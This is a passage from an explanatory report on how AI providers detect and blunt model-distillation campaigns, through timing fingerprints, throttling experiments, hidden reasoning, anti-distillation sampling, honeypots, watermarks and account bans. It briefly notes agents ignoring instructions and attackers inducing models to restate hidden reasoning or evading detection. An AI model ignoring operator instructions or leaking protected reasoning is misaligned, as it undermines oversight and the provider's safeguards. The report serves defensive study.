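Honest users often act alike. Before a homework deadline, hundreds of students ask about the same problems, and a company's scripts may send the same template from several accounts. A monitor that looks for the most coordinated group will find one every week, so a campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most distinctive honest groups do. Khilar calls this limit the benign-coordination barrier. At a permitted false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the barrier is the score that the highest-scoring honest group exceeds in only 1 per cent of weeks.

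If some honest groups ask exactly what a campaign would ask, no better statistic can get around the barrier. Suppose such a group appears in 5 per cent of weeks. To keep false alarms to 1 per cent of all weeks, the monitor can raise an alarm in at most one in five of the weeks when the group appears. Since a campaign looks the same as this group, the monitor can catch it at most one time in five. In general,

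detection rate ≤ permitted false-alarm rate ÷ share of weeks with an identical honest group.

The barrier also changes over time. Khilar compared the strongest shared pattern in real traffic with the strongest one left after shuffling queries between accounts. The ratio rose from 1.14 in the design period to 2.22 in the test period, so honest users had become noticeably more coordinated. A provider has to keep measuring this ratio in its own traffic.

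If a campaign differs even slightly from honest groups, the provider can accumulate evidence over time. The expected wait is roughly

ln(1 ÷ false-alarm rate) ÷ evidence per week,

where the evidence is the average logarithm of how much more likely the week's score is with a campaign than without one. For a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the top of the fraction is 4.6. A campaign that gives 1.5 units of evidence a week takes about three weeks to detect. If a disguise cuts the evidence to 0.15, detection takes about seven months, by which time the attacker may have everything it wanted.

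The test differs from real conditions most in the share of accounts that belong to attackers. Campaign accounts made up 14 to 50 per cent of Khilar's test groups, while all abusive accounts made up 0.2 per cent in the earlier example of a provider with 10 million accounts. When the share was 2.5 per cent or below, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms low.

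In an experiment that diluted a campaign from 20 per cent of accounts to 0.5 per cent, the unhollowed monitor's detection rate fell from 100 per cent to zero. The monitor had failed because it was selecting the wrong group of accounts. When Khilar gave it the list of accounts in the campaign, their score still passed the threshold every time. A version that examined up to 20 candidate groups found nearly all the plain campaigns in large populations, but only with thresholds that a provider couldn't have known in advance. At the error rate measured in the 17 weeks, that version would flag about 160 honest accounts a week in a population of 100,000.

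If a campaign is already growing while the provider sets its thresholds, the monitor learns to treat it as normal. In the frozen test, this cut the hollowed monitor's detection rate from 98 to 32 per cent. Khilar recommends keeping old copies of the reference and the thresholds for comparison. In the design period, an old reference raised one version's detection rate from 12 to 44 per cent, with false alarms in 5 per cent of cases.

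### Accounts that take turns

Software that spreads work over many accounts also leaves traces in the timing of its requests. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, used only the times when each request arrived and when its answer ended. The software usually runs a fixed number of workers, each of which sends a request, waits for the full answer and then sends another. The software's dispatcher chooses which account's API key to use for each request.

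If eight workers share forty keys, at most eight requests are ever in progress, and when one key falls idle, its worker soon starts a request on another. Forty unrelated customers don't coordinate like this, so the number using the model at once varies much more.

The occupancy ratio, *R*, measures the difference:

*R* = variance of the group's total requests in progress ÷ sum of the variances for the individual keys

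Suppose each of the eight workers is busy 80 per cent of the time and picks a key at random. The total averages 6.4 requests in progress, with a variance of 8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.28. The variances of the forty individual keys add up to about 6.27, so *R*, the ratio of the two, is 1.28 ÷ 6.27, or about 0.2. For unrelated customers, the variance of the total is about the sum of the individual variances, so *R* is about 1. When Khilar ran such a program against a real model server, *R* was 0.075 for eight workers on forty keys and averaged 1.004 for random groups of forty simulated users.

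Some dispatchers go through their keys in strict rotation, which gives every key almost the same number of requests. Khilar found this pattern in logs from Chutes, a public platform for running AI models, where 46 accounts had each completed between 183 and 191 requests in one hour. Random assignment would have put most of the counts between about 160 and 215. In another hour, 56 accounts had each completed between 167 and 175 requests. Nobody outside the platform knows who ran these accounts, and sharing work this way may be legitimate there.

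An honest company can produce the same timing. Khilar included one that spread its work over ten keys with four workers. Its ratio was 0.087, very close to the campaign's, and the classifier gave both the same label. If companies like this outnumber campaigns by ten to one, about 91 per cent of the groups that a timing search finds will be honest. Keys billed to one company are already linked, so the difficulty comes from resellers and teams that use separate accounts.

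Searching a whole site by timing is also slow. Even a strong rotation pattern among 100,000 keys would take about three and a half hours to detect under test conditions, and nearly three times as long in traffic like the Chutes logs. When Khilar planted a rotating campaign in those logs, the frozen search failed to find it within an hour.

### From a few certain accounts to the rest

Timing is more useful when the provider already knows that some accounts belong to the campaign, for example from an extraction alarm or a shared stolen card. Khilar calls these accounts the seed and scores every other account by how well it fits with them. The possible scores measure whether an account tends to be busy when the seed is idle, whether its requests often start just after the seed's answers end, or whether it is busy at the same time as the seed. To choose among these scores, the method hides each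 seed account in turn and checks which score works best for finding it again.

Khilar reports the results as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated one. Random ranking would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. With a fifth of the accounts as the seed, the method reached an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes for four kinds of pool, including the honest company's. These tests covered 742 keys on Khilar's own server and 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts in the Chutes logs.

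The ranking worked less well on other dispatchers. The AUC was between 0.64 and 0.81 for pools that rotated keys strictly or kept each key until it reached a limit. For AI agents that used one key for a whole task, the ranking was no better than chance. The seed also has to be fairly clean. When half of its accounts were unrelated, the AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.15.

A ranking with a high AUC can still place many unrelated accounts near the top. In a run with 703 keys, the ranking for one forty-key campaign had an AUC of 0.97, which means that about 3 per cent of the 663 unrelated keys, or 20, ranked above a typical campaign key. When Khilar took the top 40 keys, 28 per cent were not part of the campaign. With the same AUC among 100,000 accounts, about 3,000 unrelated accounts would rank above a typical campaign account. A large provider would therefore need another link, such as a rare sign-up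 detail, to narrow the list before anyone reviewed it.

The monitor can't find a small campaign in a large population unaided, but it can use the content matrix to find most of the remaining accounts once someone has identified about 30 per cent of them. Khilar started with that share of a campaign's accounts and added the 50 accounts whose deviations best matched theirs. The combined set included 96 to 100 per cent of the campaign, in populations of up to 10,000. Khilar already knew the size of the campaign, which a provider would have to guess.

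A provider investigating a 50-account campaign might start with ten accounts that an extraction alarm has flagged and rank the others by timing and by content. It could then first review accounts that rank near the top of both lists and share a rare payment or device detail. Anthropic says it tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one, which lets it act against the whole operation. If a provider banned the first ten accounts immediately, it would stop gathering timing evidence from them, but the extraction continues while it waits. A short delay may be worthwhile, since the timing method needs only 10 to 20 minutes for the pools it handles well.

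Timing cannot link accounts that each carry one steady stream of work, because many honest automated jobs look the same. Avoiding detection this way can slow the attacker down. In simulations against the Chutes traffic, the best evasion kept 55 to 61 per cent of normal throughput when each account had a strict request limit and the attacker could run only a few workers. Evasion reduced throughput much less when limits were loose or the attacker had many workers. Strict limits on new accounts therefore also make coordinated accounts harder to hide.

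### Slowing one group to see whether another reacts

Khilar's random throttling can shrink a campaign and can also test a suspected link between accounts. The provider slows one group of accounts in weeks chosen by coin toss and watches a second group that may have the same operator. If the second group's traffic rises when the first group slows down, one operator may be moving work between them.

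The provider chooses the throttled weeks at random because traffic also changes with holidays, exams and product launches. Twelve weeks allow 2¹² = 4,096 possible schedules, or 4,094 without the two that throttle every week or no week. Suppose the second group sends an average of 900 mathematics queries in throttled weeks and 600 in normal weeks, a difference of 300. The provider recalculates the difference for every possible schedule, using the same traffic. If only 8 schedules give a difference of 300 or more, the probability of such a result by chance is 8 ÷ 4,094, or about 0.2 per cent. The calculation is valid however unusual the honest traffic is, and an attacker who has corrupted the monitor's reference can't affect the coin tosses.

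In simulation, the test caught every campaign that moved its work to accounts outside the throttled group. When there was no campaign, it gave one false positive in 120 runs at the 1 per cent level. But honest teams also move work when some of their accounts slow down. A simulated honest team of 20 accounts, which shared a work queue and had half its accounts in the throttled group, triggered the test in 82 to 98 per cent of runs. Such a team would be slowed in about half the weeks of a three-month period and then come under suspicion because its software had moved work to the unthrottled accounts.

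Twelve weeks is also nearly as long as the period over which Anthropic measured Alibaba's campaign. The same calculation works with shorter intervals, so a provider might finish within days by tossing the coin every few hours. Khilar did not test this, and it would work less well on a slow campaign, whose accounts may send nothing for hours, than on a busy one.

A gentler experiment delays the end of some answers by a fraction of a second, also at random. If requests on other accounts then start late only after the delayed answers, one program is probably controlling all the accounts. Khilar used a delay of 150 milliseconds, which added an average of 76 milliseconds per answer across all users. The test linked both halves of several simulated pools, but it also linked the honest company's keys. The signal disappeared when the client software waited for irregular intervals of two seconds or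 more between requests.

### Why relays are hardest to link

Relays weaken all of this evidence. Their questions come from real people, so an identical honest group may be present every week. If so, the share of weeks in the detection-rate formula is 1, and a monitor with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate can catch the relay at most 1 per cent of the time. This limit applies to any test that uses only the queries, however much data it has.

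The argument assumes that each relay account's traffic looks exactly like a real user's, which may not be true. An account that carries questions from six strangers in one day may switch between languages, professions and unfinished conversations in a way one person rarely would. A company that forwards only valuable requests, as DeepSeek did with coding sessions, also changes the mix of subjects. Khilar did not simulate relays in the content study, so nobody has published how much these differences help. The differences would largely disappear if each account carried only one person's questions.

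How well timing links accounts depends on how the relay assigns requests to them. Khilar's classifier recognised a simulated relay that used its accounts in strict rotation, and it gave the same label to the groups of 46 and 56 accounts in the Chutes logs. A relay that chose accounts at random had an occupancy ratio near 1 under normal load, like unrelated customers. Low volume makes linking harder still. Khilar's analysis of the Chutes logs left out accounts with fewer than ten requests an hour, or 240 a day. The average account in Moonshot's relay had about six exchanges a day, one-fortieth of that minimum.

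A provider that suspects a particular company could look for the relay from the other end. Its staff could use the company's public service like any other customer, ask questions containing an invented phrase, and search their own logs for that phrase. If the company relays 1 in 100 requests, 300 such questions would give a 95 per cent chance that at least one arrives:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A match would identify a relay account with near certainty, which no statistical test of ordinary traffic can do. Matching would not work where the provider keeps no record of the content, and each match might reveal only one account out of thousands. Investigators would still depend mostly on payment cards, devices and sign-up records to find the others.

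## Reducing what each answer gives away

Providers will miss some extraction however closely they watch their accounts, and a relay may never look suspicious. Providers can still change what they send back so that a student model learns less from each answer. These changes work even on accounts nobody has flagged, but some also make the service worse for honest customers.

### Hidden reasoning and its summary

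Providers hide reasoning traces because the traces are such good training data. Google used to show users the reasoning of its Gemini models, and *s1* drew its collection of 59,000 examples from it. Google then quickly hid the reasoning, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. The change took this source of data away from academic researchers as well as copiers.

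Many providers now return a summary instead. In the earlier train example, the summary might contain only "I added the journey time to the departure time." A student trained on the summary learns which method to choose but has to work out the individual steps itself.

In OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security work, student models trained on exact reasoning traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries, even after some reinforcement learning, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). O'Shei gives no figure for the gap.

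A student can still learn a lot without the teacher's reasoning trace. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained small models on a teacher's actions and left the space for reasoning empty. A second training penalty kept each student close to its original behaviour so that it didn't forget how to reason. When allowed to reason again, the students reasoned in their own style but acted more like the teacher. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. AppWorld tests a model's ability to carry out tasks in simulated phone and web apps, and SWE-bench Verified tests its ability to fix real software bugs.

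| Teacher | What the student saw | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Actions only | AppWorld | 7% | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Actions and short summaries of the reasoning | AppWorld | 7% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Visible outputs and OpenAI's own summaries | AppWorld | 7% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Visible outputs and OpenAI's own summaries | SWE-bench Verified | 3% | 28% |

With the Qwen teacher, the student gained 11 points from actions alone and another 17 when summaries were added. Hiding the full trace therefore makes copying less efficient, but the summaries that providers show instead are also valuable training data. A provider could shorten or drop them, but that would further reduce the service's usefulness to customers.

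Anthropic already bills customers for reasoning as output tokens, even when it doesn't return the text. If Opus 5.5 writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer, the customer pays 10 cents for the output, including 8 cents for the reasoning.

O'Shei objects that these customers also need the reasoning to supervise AI agents. The reasoning isn't always reliable, but it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and an operator who sees it in time can keep the agent from deleting something. This is a good objection, because a summary may leave out the one sentence in which the agent decides to ignore an instruction. Customers who run agents on long, unsupervised jobs face the greatest risk. Providers could offer full traces to vetted customers, much as they do with restricted capabilities.

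### Preserved thinking

Hidden reasoning still leaves the provider's servers. Software that talks to Claude through the API resends the whole conversation with every new message, including Claude's earlier reasoning. Anthropic encrypts this reasoning into "thinking blocks", which the customer can store but not read.

Encryption doesn't fully solve the problem, because Claude has to be able to read the blocks. Attackers have induced models to restate their hidden reasoning. In the July campaign against OpenAI, the operators did this without breaking the encryption or getting into a database.

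Anthropic responded with a rule it calls preserved thinking. According to its help article *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that each thinking block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything before the block has changed, the API returns an error. Developers can instead have the API remove the affected blocks, and Claude then answers without that reasoning.

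Suppose a coding agent has worked through 40 messages, and its software replaces the first 30 with a short summary to save space. Any thinking blocks in the last ten messages now follow a different history, so they all fail the check. If the API drops them, Claude may have to work out its earlier decisions again. Anthropic warns that dropping the blocks can use many more output tokens and recommends it only as a stopgap.

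For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the rule applies only to API accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. The exemption for older accounts makes them more attractive to steal. For the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule applies to every API account. It also covers customers who buy through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so an attacker can't avoid it by changing supplier.

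Further restrictions limit which models and accounts can use the reasoning. A developer guide, also titled *Preserved thinking*, explains that Opus 5.5, for example, can't read Fable 5.1's blocks. This keeps a stronger model's reasoning away from models with weaker safeguards. Blocks from the 5.2 models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also work only in the account that produced them or a linked one, such as another account in the same organisation. A banned operator therefore can't continue the same conversations in a new, unlinked account with the reasoning intact. With many recent models, the API can also ignore blocks from an account that is no longer in good standing.

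The restriction to one account also protects honest users. Thinking blocks can contain private information, and someone who finds a leaked transcript can't use another account to extract it.

Most of the burden falls on developers whose software edits earlier messages. They commonly do this to shorten a long conversation, insert a reminder or change the available tools. Anthropic offers replacements for some of these edits, including a tool that summarises older messages on its own servers, but developers have to rewrite their software to use them. People who use Claude's own apps or Claude Code don't have to change anything.

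Deleting sensitive information is more awkward, because the developer also has to remove every thinking block that follows it. If a user pastes a password into the third message of a conversation, deleting it protects the user's privacy, but Claude loses its earlier reasoning for almost the whole conversation.

In February Anthropic said it was developing safeguards that would not degrade the experience for legitimate customers. Preserved thinking nearly meets that goal for people who use the apps, and it can lower some developers' bills because the API can reuse text it has already processed when the conversation is unchanged. It falls somewhat short for a small company that has to rebuild a working product.

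### The results at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October Anthropic reported early evidence that its new methods had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted by around 90 to 99 per cent, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

This is a large drop, but it is easy to overinterpret. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the figure would miss a campaign that used a new, unnoticed method. A count of reasoning tokens also leaves out ordinary answers and summaries, from which Kopiczko's students learned so much. Attackers had also had little time to adapt, since preserved thinking covered only accounts created in the six weeks before the announcement, plus any that used the newest models.

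Cutting the data by 90 per cent can reduce what a student learns by much less than 90 per cent. In Khilar's small tests, a student trained on a tenth of the exchanges still made nearly half of the gain. But a laboratory that now gets a hundredth of the data it used to get is much worse off, especially if it can no longer choose the best examples from a large collection.

OpenAI measured how often attacks succeed, not how much data attackers collect. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent in tests with six attacking models, according to an automatically generated brief from the Chinese news site DoNews.

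At 2.1 cents per attempt, the price used earlier for a short exchange, these rates give the average cost of one successful extraction:

Earlier prompts: $0.021 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 4 cents before, and $0.021 ÷ 0.002 = $10.50 after

Current request: $0.021 ÷ 0.229 ≈ 9 cents before, and $0.021 ÷ 0.009 ≈ $2.33 after

An attacker would choose the cheaper route, so the cost of a trace has risen nearly sixtyfold, from about 4 cents to about $2.33. The attacker also has to make about 110 attempts for each success, which gives OpenAI many more chances to notice the attack. Real attackers may do better or worse than the ones in OpenAI's tests.

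To get there, OpenAI trained the model to resist such attacks and added classifiers that check both requests and answers. The classifiers also check what the model sends to outside tools, in case it contains hidden reasoning. OpenAI's API now ties reasoning to the messages before it, as Anthropic's does. When someone edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API drops the later reasoning automatically, while Anthropic's returns an error unless the developer has chosen otherwise. Dropping the reasoning keeps old software running. An error is more disruptive, but a developer will notice it, whereas an agent that has lost its reasoning may just do worse work.

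### Giving many accounts the same random choices

None of this protects the visible answer, which the customer has to be able to read. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposes a way to make the answer itself less useful for training another model, called the student. A model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. This method shifts the choice towards tokens that are likely to hinder the student's training. Students learned significantly less from these answers than from equally accurate answers generated with more randomness. The provider can adjust the strength of the effect, but more protection means less accurate answers for everyone.

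Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, try to avoid that trade-off by leaving the probabilities alone and controlling the random numbers. A computer generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. Providers normally use a fresh seed for every request. Under the new method, the provider sorts questions into topics by their embeddings and calculates

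seed = *F*(topic, number of questions this account has asked on the topic),

where *F* is a secret function that never gives two different inputs the same seed.

Suppose someone with one account asks three questions about train times. They get seeds 1, 2 and 3, so the answers are as varied as they would have been without the defence. An operator who asks similar questions from 50 accounts gets seed 1 for each account's first question, seed 2 for each second question, and so on. Each round of 50 questions produces much the same answer 50 times, and the student model learns little from the repeats.

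The theory gives a rough idea of how much the attacker loses in the simplest case, where every account asks for the same thing. It sets an upper limit on the gap between a student's performance in training and on new examples. Under a common assumption, this limit shrinks with the square root of the number of independent examples. An attacker with 50 accounts making 20,000 requests each would normally have a million independent examples. Under the defence there are only 20,000, so the limit is √50, or about 7, times as high. The protection weakens as the attacker's questions spread over more topics.

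In the main test, the researchers had a large teacher model answer mathematics and programming problems, each worded ten ways. They trained student models on answers produced with normal sampling and, separately, on answers produced with the defence. To imitate errors in sorting questions by topic, they gave questions on the same topic the same seed only 70 per cent of the time.

| Test | Student | Gain with normal sampling | Gain with the defence | Share of the gain lost |
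|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.8 points | 19.1 points | 36% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 49.5 | 36.4 | 26% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 14.6 | 8.9 | 39% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 26.5 | 21.4 | 19% |
| HumanEval, programming | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 8.5 | 44% |

The students kept more than half of their gain in every case. The test also favoured the defence because it used rewordings of the same problem. An attacker who asks 10,000 different questions once each gives the defence few repeats to act on. The teacher's reasoning mode was off, so the test did not cover reasoning traces.

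A second experiment, with image models, showed how much the defence depends on accurate sorting. The researchers split a million requests over 50 accounts and scored the student's pictures by their distance from real photographs, so a lower score is better. The student scored 8.5 without the defence and 29.8 with it at full strength. When the sorting and the sharing of random numbers were both at 70 per cent, the student scored 9.2, only slightly worse than with no defence.

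Diao and colleagues call the method lossless because each account gets answers of the same quality and variety as before. That is true for each account, but answers can repeat across accounts. Two pupils who ask the model the same homework question, each as their first on that topic, could hand in the same essay. A company that runs one job over many accounts would get less variety than it paid for. The provider also has to keep a running count of the topics each customer asks about, which a law firm with a zero data retention contract may not accept.

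The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who worked out how the provider sorts questions could arrange them to avoid the repeats. But one way of doing this would put similar questions into fewer accounts, which would be busier and therefore easier to detect. The defense would have little effect on a relay, because its users ask about unrelated things.

### A trap made of useless facts

In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) propose a honeypot, a decoy that wastes an attacker's time. It consists of true but useless knowledge, such as the old medical theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. They built collections of 1,500 topics each, keeping only topics that raised a test model's score by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each topic's answer mentions three others in the collection.

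The defence targets software that chooses its next question from names in the last answer, favouring those its student model has learned least about. When an account looks suspicious, the provider adds to its answers a sentence mentioning a topic from the collection. The attacker's software asks about that topic, gets an answer with three more unfamiliar names and follows those too, using up its limited number of questions on facts that don't help.

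In tests with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the teacher and Llama-3.1-8B as the student, the trap reduced agreement between their answers by an average of 6.2 per cent across medical, financial and legal questions. It did not reduce accuracy for the simulated honest users.

That is a modest effect, but honest users might be affected more in practice. An account starts with a suspicion score of 0.20. A question of at least eight tokens adds 0.15, and words such as "explain" or "which" can add as much as 0.15 more. "Explain which nerve controls the muscles of the thumb" could therefore bring the score to 0.50 immediately, and the threshold is 0.60. The rest of the score depends on the length of the session relative to the attacker's total budget of questions. If the budget is 200, someone who keeps asking such questions passes the threshold after about 29 of them, which a medical student might reach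 in an evening's revision. A real provider would have to guess the attacker's budget.

The researchers used standard test questions to represent honest users, so their result provides little evidence about long study sessions. A wrongly suspected student would get a correct answer followed by an odd remark about medical history, which is irritating but fairly harmless.

The trap would probably do little against the campaigns of 2026. Dai and Dong found that an attacker who splits the work over several sessions can delay the trap, and these campaigns used thousands of accounts. The trap also works less well against attackers who don't base their questions on earlier answers. A relay's questions come from its users, and Alibaba put the same instruction into every request.

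### Watermarks and other traces of copying

A watermark is a hidden pattern in an answer's text that lets the provider later test whether another company's model learned from that text. It doesn't make the answer harder to learn from. In a common design, a secret key splits the possible choices for each word into two halves, and the model slightly favours one half.

Suppose ordinary text uses the favoured words 50 per cent of the time and a student trained on watermarked answers uses them 52 per cent of the time. Nobody would notice this by reading. But in 10,000 words of ordinary text, the provider would expect 5,000 favoured words, with a standard deviation of 50. The student's 5,200 are four standard deviations above that, and a count at least that high would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests.

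In their review of the field, Diao and colleagues report earlier findings that this pattern survives in the student even when only a small fraction of its training data was watermarked. They also note that most watermarks slightly change the model's choice of words, which may reduce quality somewhat for every customer. *Watermark Basins* (2026) develops a test that needs only the suspect model's answers, so a provider can use it on a rival's model without access to the model's internals. The test can detect copying only after it has happened.

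Some researchers look for traces that nobody planted. Many large models contain specialised parts, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) argues that a student model picks up some of its teacher's habits in choosing experts, along with its answers. These habits are harder to disguise than a model saying it is Claude, which a laboratory can remove with a little extra training. If investigators can't see inside the suspect model, they train a second model to imitate it and examine that one, which makes the evidence more indirect and so easier for a laboratory to dispute.

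Watermarks are most useful where the other defences are weakest. A watermark would have stayed in the transcripts that SenseTime bought, and it would stay in the answers that a relay passes on. If the provider shared the secret key, outsiders could also repeat the test on a rival's model, so the provider's accusation would no longer rest entirely on logs that only it can read.

A positive watermark test shows only that watermarked text was in the training data. People publish Claude's answers on websites, and a company that collects web pages for training will pick up some of them without opening any false accounts. To prove that the company ran an extraction campaign, the provider would still need evidence from the accounts. It could use a separate watermark for a group of accounts it already suspects, since text from that group is less likely to reach a rival through a public website.

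### Secretly altering answers for suspected copiers

The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommends "targeted changes to responses when malicious distillation is suspected", according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Such changes work best if the customer doesn't notice them.

Secrecy helps the defender. A banned operator knows that the provider has found the account and can move to another. An operator who keeps receiving plausible answers has no reason to move, and may discover the problem only after paying to train a model on bad data. Even the possibility of bad data might deter some laboratories, because they could no longer trust what they collected without checking it.

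However, answers are easiest to check for the skills that laboratories most want to copy. Laboratories can run a program to see whether it works, compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, and confirm that a capture-the-flag player has found the hidden text. Slightly wrong answers are much harder to catch in medicine, law or history, but honest customers would also find them hardest to spot in those fields.

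Some of those customers will be flagged as suspects. In the earlier example of a provider with 10 million accounts, 998 honest accounts remained flagged even after human review. If each sends 50 requests a day and the provider spoils one answer in 20, these accounts will receive about 35,000 bad answers in two weeks. Unlike a customer who loses an account, a pharmacist who gets a wrong dose or an engineer who gets a faulty calculation has no reason to complain and may act on the answer.

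Secretly degrading answers is especially risky for honest evaluators, because their traffic looks so much like extraction. Evaluators who received degraded answers would publish test results that understated what the model can do, and other people might rely on those results to judge whether it is safe.

Even when the suspicion is correct, false answers may harm innocent users. Any meant for Moonshot would also have gone to the Kimi users whose questions it relayed.

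A policy of giving false answers to suspects also can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. Once a provider announces that it may do this, every customer has to wonder whether a strange answer is a mistake or deliberately false. If the company sells reliable answers, that doubt could harm the business more than the copying.

Withholding information is much easier to justify than adding errors. For a suspected account, a provider could return shorter explanations, leave out the reasoning summary, use the shared random numbers or add a distinctive watermark. These measures would hurt a laboratory that is extracting capabilities less than false data would, but a wrongly suspected customer would still get answers that are safe to act on.

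## Responding to a suspected campaign

A provider's responses to a suspected campaign range from reading an account's traffic more closely to banning thousands of accounts on the same day. Sending a suspected account less useful answers is one of the milder options. The choice depends on how sure the provider is, how much a mistake would hurt an honest customer, and whether the provider can reverse the response.

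### From watching to banning

Suppose a response costs an honest customer *H* and prevents harm worth *B* if the customer is an attacker. If *p* is the probability that the account is abusive, the response is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means

*p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*).

If slowing an account down would cost an honest customer $5 in lost time but prevent $15 of copying by a dishonest one, the provider needs to be at least 25 per cent sure that the account is copying before slowing it down. If a ban would cost an honest customer $400 and prevent $100 of copying by a dishonest one, the provider needs to be at least 80 per cent sure. The percentages in the table are illustrative.

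| Response | Confidence needed | Can the provider undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Watch: keep the records and have someone read the traffic | 5% | It can stop, but the reviewer has already seen private conversations |
| Slow down: apply the limits of a new account | 25% | Yes, within minutes |
| Ask for identification | 40% | It can drop the demand, but an attacker now knows about the suspicion and an honest customer may have left |
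| Block requests | 50%, for the request itself | Yes, though a customer's automated job may have failed |
| Ban one account | 80% | It can reopen the account, but not recover the customer's missed deadlines |
| Ban the linked group | 80%, for every account in the group | As above, but correcting a mistake may take much longer |

The confidence needed to act depends on the stakes. Blocking a request for help with a dangerous virus makes sense at far lower confidence because the request could do so much harm, while cutting off a hospital's software would require much higher confidence.

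In the earlier example of a provider with 10 million accounts, 64 per cent of the accounts its detector flagged were abusive. By this table, that justifies every response short of a ban. After human review the figure was 94 per cent, which is enough for a ban.

### One case, step by step

Suppose a detector flags a three-day-old account that sends hundreds of programming problems a day using the same template. The provider keeps the records, assigns a reviewer and lowers the account's limit to 50 requests a day. New accounts often have low limits, so the change reveals little about the provider's suspicions.

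Asking for identification could alert the operator of the flagged account, so investigators look for linked accounts first. They find 30 that share a rare payment or device detail with it and judge each 95 per cent likely to belong to the campaign. Another 10 match only in the timing of their activity, and they judge each of these 50 per cent likely to belong.

The provider then asks all 41 accounts for identification at the same time, and blocks any request that tries to extract reasoning while it waits. Suppose 70 per cent of attackers fail or ignore the check, compared with 2 per cent of honest customers. Failing or ignoring it multiplies the odds that an account is abusive by 0.70 ÷ 0.02 = 35, and passing multiplies them by 0.30 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.31.

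| Accounts | Before the check | After a failure | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flagged account | 64% | 98% | 36% |
| 30 with a shared rare detail | 95% | 99.8% | 85% |
| 10 with similar timing only | 50% | 97% | 23% |

The provider bans every account that failed the identity check, all in the same hour. It restores normal limits to accounts that passed and were flagged only for their timing. Accounts that passed but share a rare detail still have an 85 per cent chance of belonging to the campaign. That is above the threshold for a ban, but about one in seven of these accounts belongs to an honest person who has just shown a passport, so a reviewer should read their traffic before the provider closes any of them.

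The calculation assumes the signs are independent, which makes the result look better than it is. For example, a privacy-minded programmer who uses a VPN and refuses to photograph a passport could be flagged and then fail the check without having done anything wrong.

### When to ban

If a provider bans the first account it finds, copying through that account stops immediately. But the ban also alerts the campaign's operator that the account was detected, and investigators lose traffic that might have led them to the operator's other accounts.

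Replacements make piecemeal bans particularly weak. Suppose an operator runs 3,000 accounts, each sending 860 exchanges a day, and can open 300 new ones a day. If the provider bans 300 a day for ten days, the operator makes up each loss within a day and is short of 150 accounts on average:

10 days × 150 × 860 ≈ 1.3 million exchanges prevented.

If the provider waits and bans all 3,000 together, the operator needs ten days to rebuild and is short of 1,500 accounts on average:

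10 days × 1,500 × 860 ≈ 12.9 million exchanges prevented.

In general, if an operator can open *r* accounts a day and the provider bans *N* at once, the operator loses *N*² ÷ 2*r* days of account use, so a ban ten times as large removes a hundred times as much use. But the operator copies at full speed while the provider waits, which here means 25.8 million exchanges in ten days. Waiting makes sense only if the provider needs the time to find the other accounts and the operator has no spare accounts ready.

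Anthropic delays enforcement to some extent while it tries to trace suspicious proxy accounts to an organisation. When it is confident that requests belong to a campaign, it blocks them and bans the associated accounts. According to 新智元, OpenAI also removes whole networks at once, and aims to leave copiers with less material and make it slower and more expensive to obtain.

The Alibaba case shows the limit of this approach. Alibaba apparently still had accounts to use after Anthropic banned the whole first pool of nearly 5,000, though Anthropic does not say how much traffic Alibaba lost in moving to the second pool. The ban may still have helped the investigation. If a distinctive prompt disappears from one set of accounts and appears in another a few hours later, the provider knows which accounts to investigate next.

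Watching a campaign can also teach a provider how such campaigns work. Anthropic says that detecting MiniMax's campaign while it was still active gave it "unprecedented visibility" into the stages from collecting data to launching a model. It has not said how long it let the traffic continue after detecting it, so outsiders cannot judge how much more MiniMax extracted in that time.

In some cases, the provider should revoke a key or block requests at once and investigate afterward from the records. Someone using a stolen key may be costing its owner $125,000 an hour, and a single answer about a restricted capability may be all an attacker needs.

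For ordinary copying, the provider can take a middle course by withholding reasoning summaries and tightening limits while investigators trace the group. The campaign's operator may notice, since the NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies run quality checks designed to detect such countermeasures. When the provider eventually bans the group, it can reveal less about how it detected them by closing all the accounts together, with the same message, some hours after the request that gave them away.

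### Signs that the campaign has only moved

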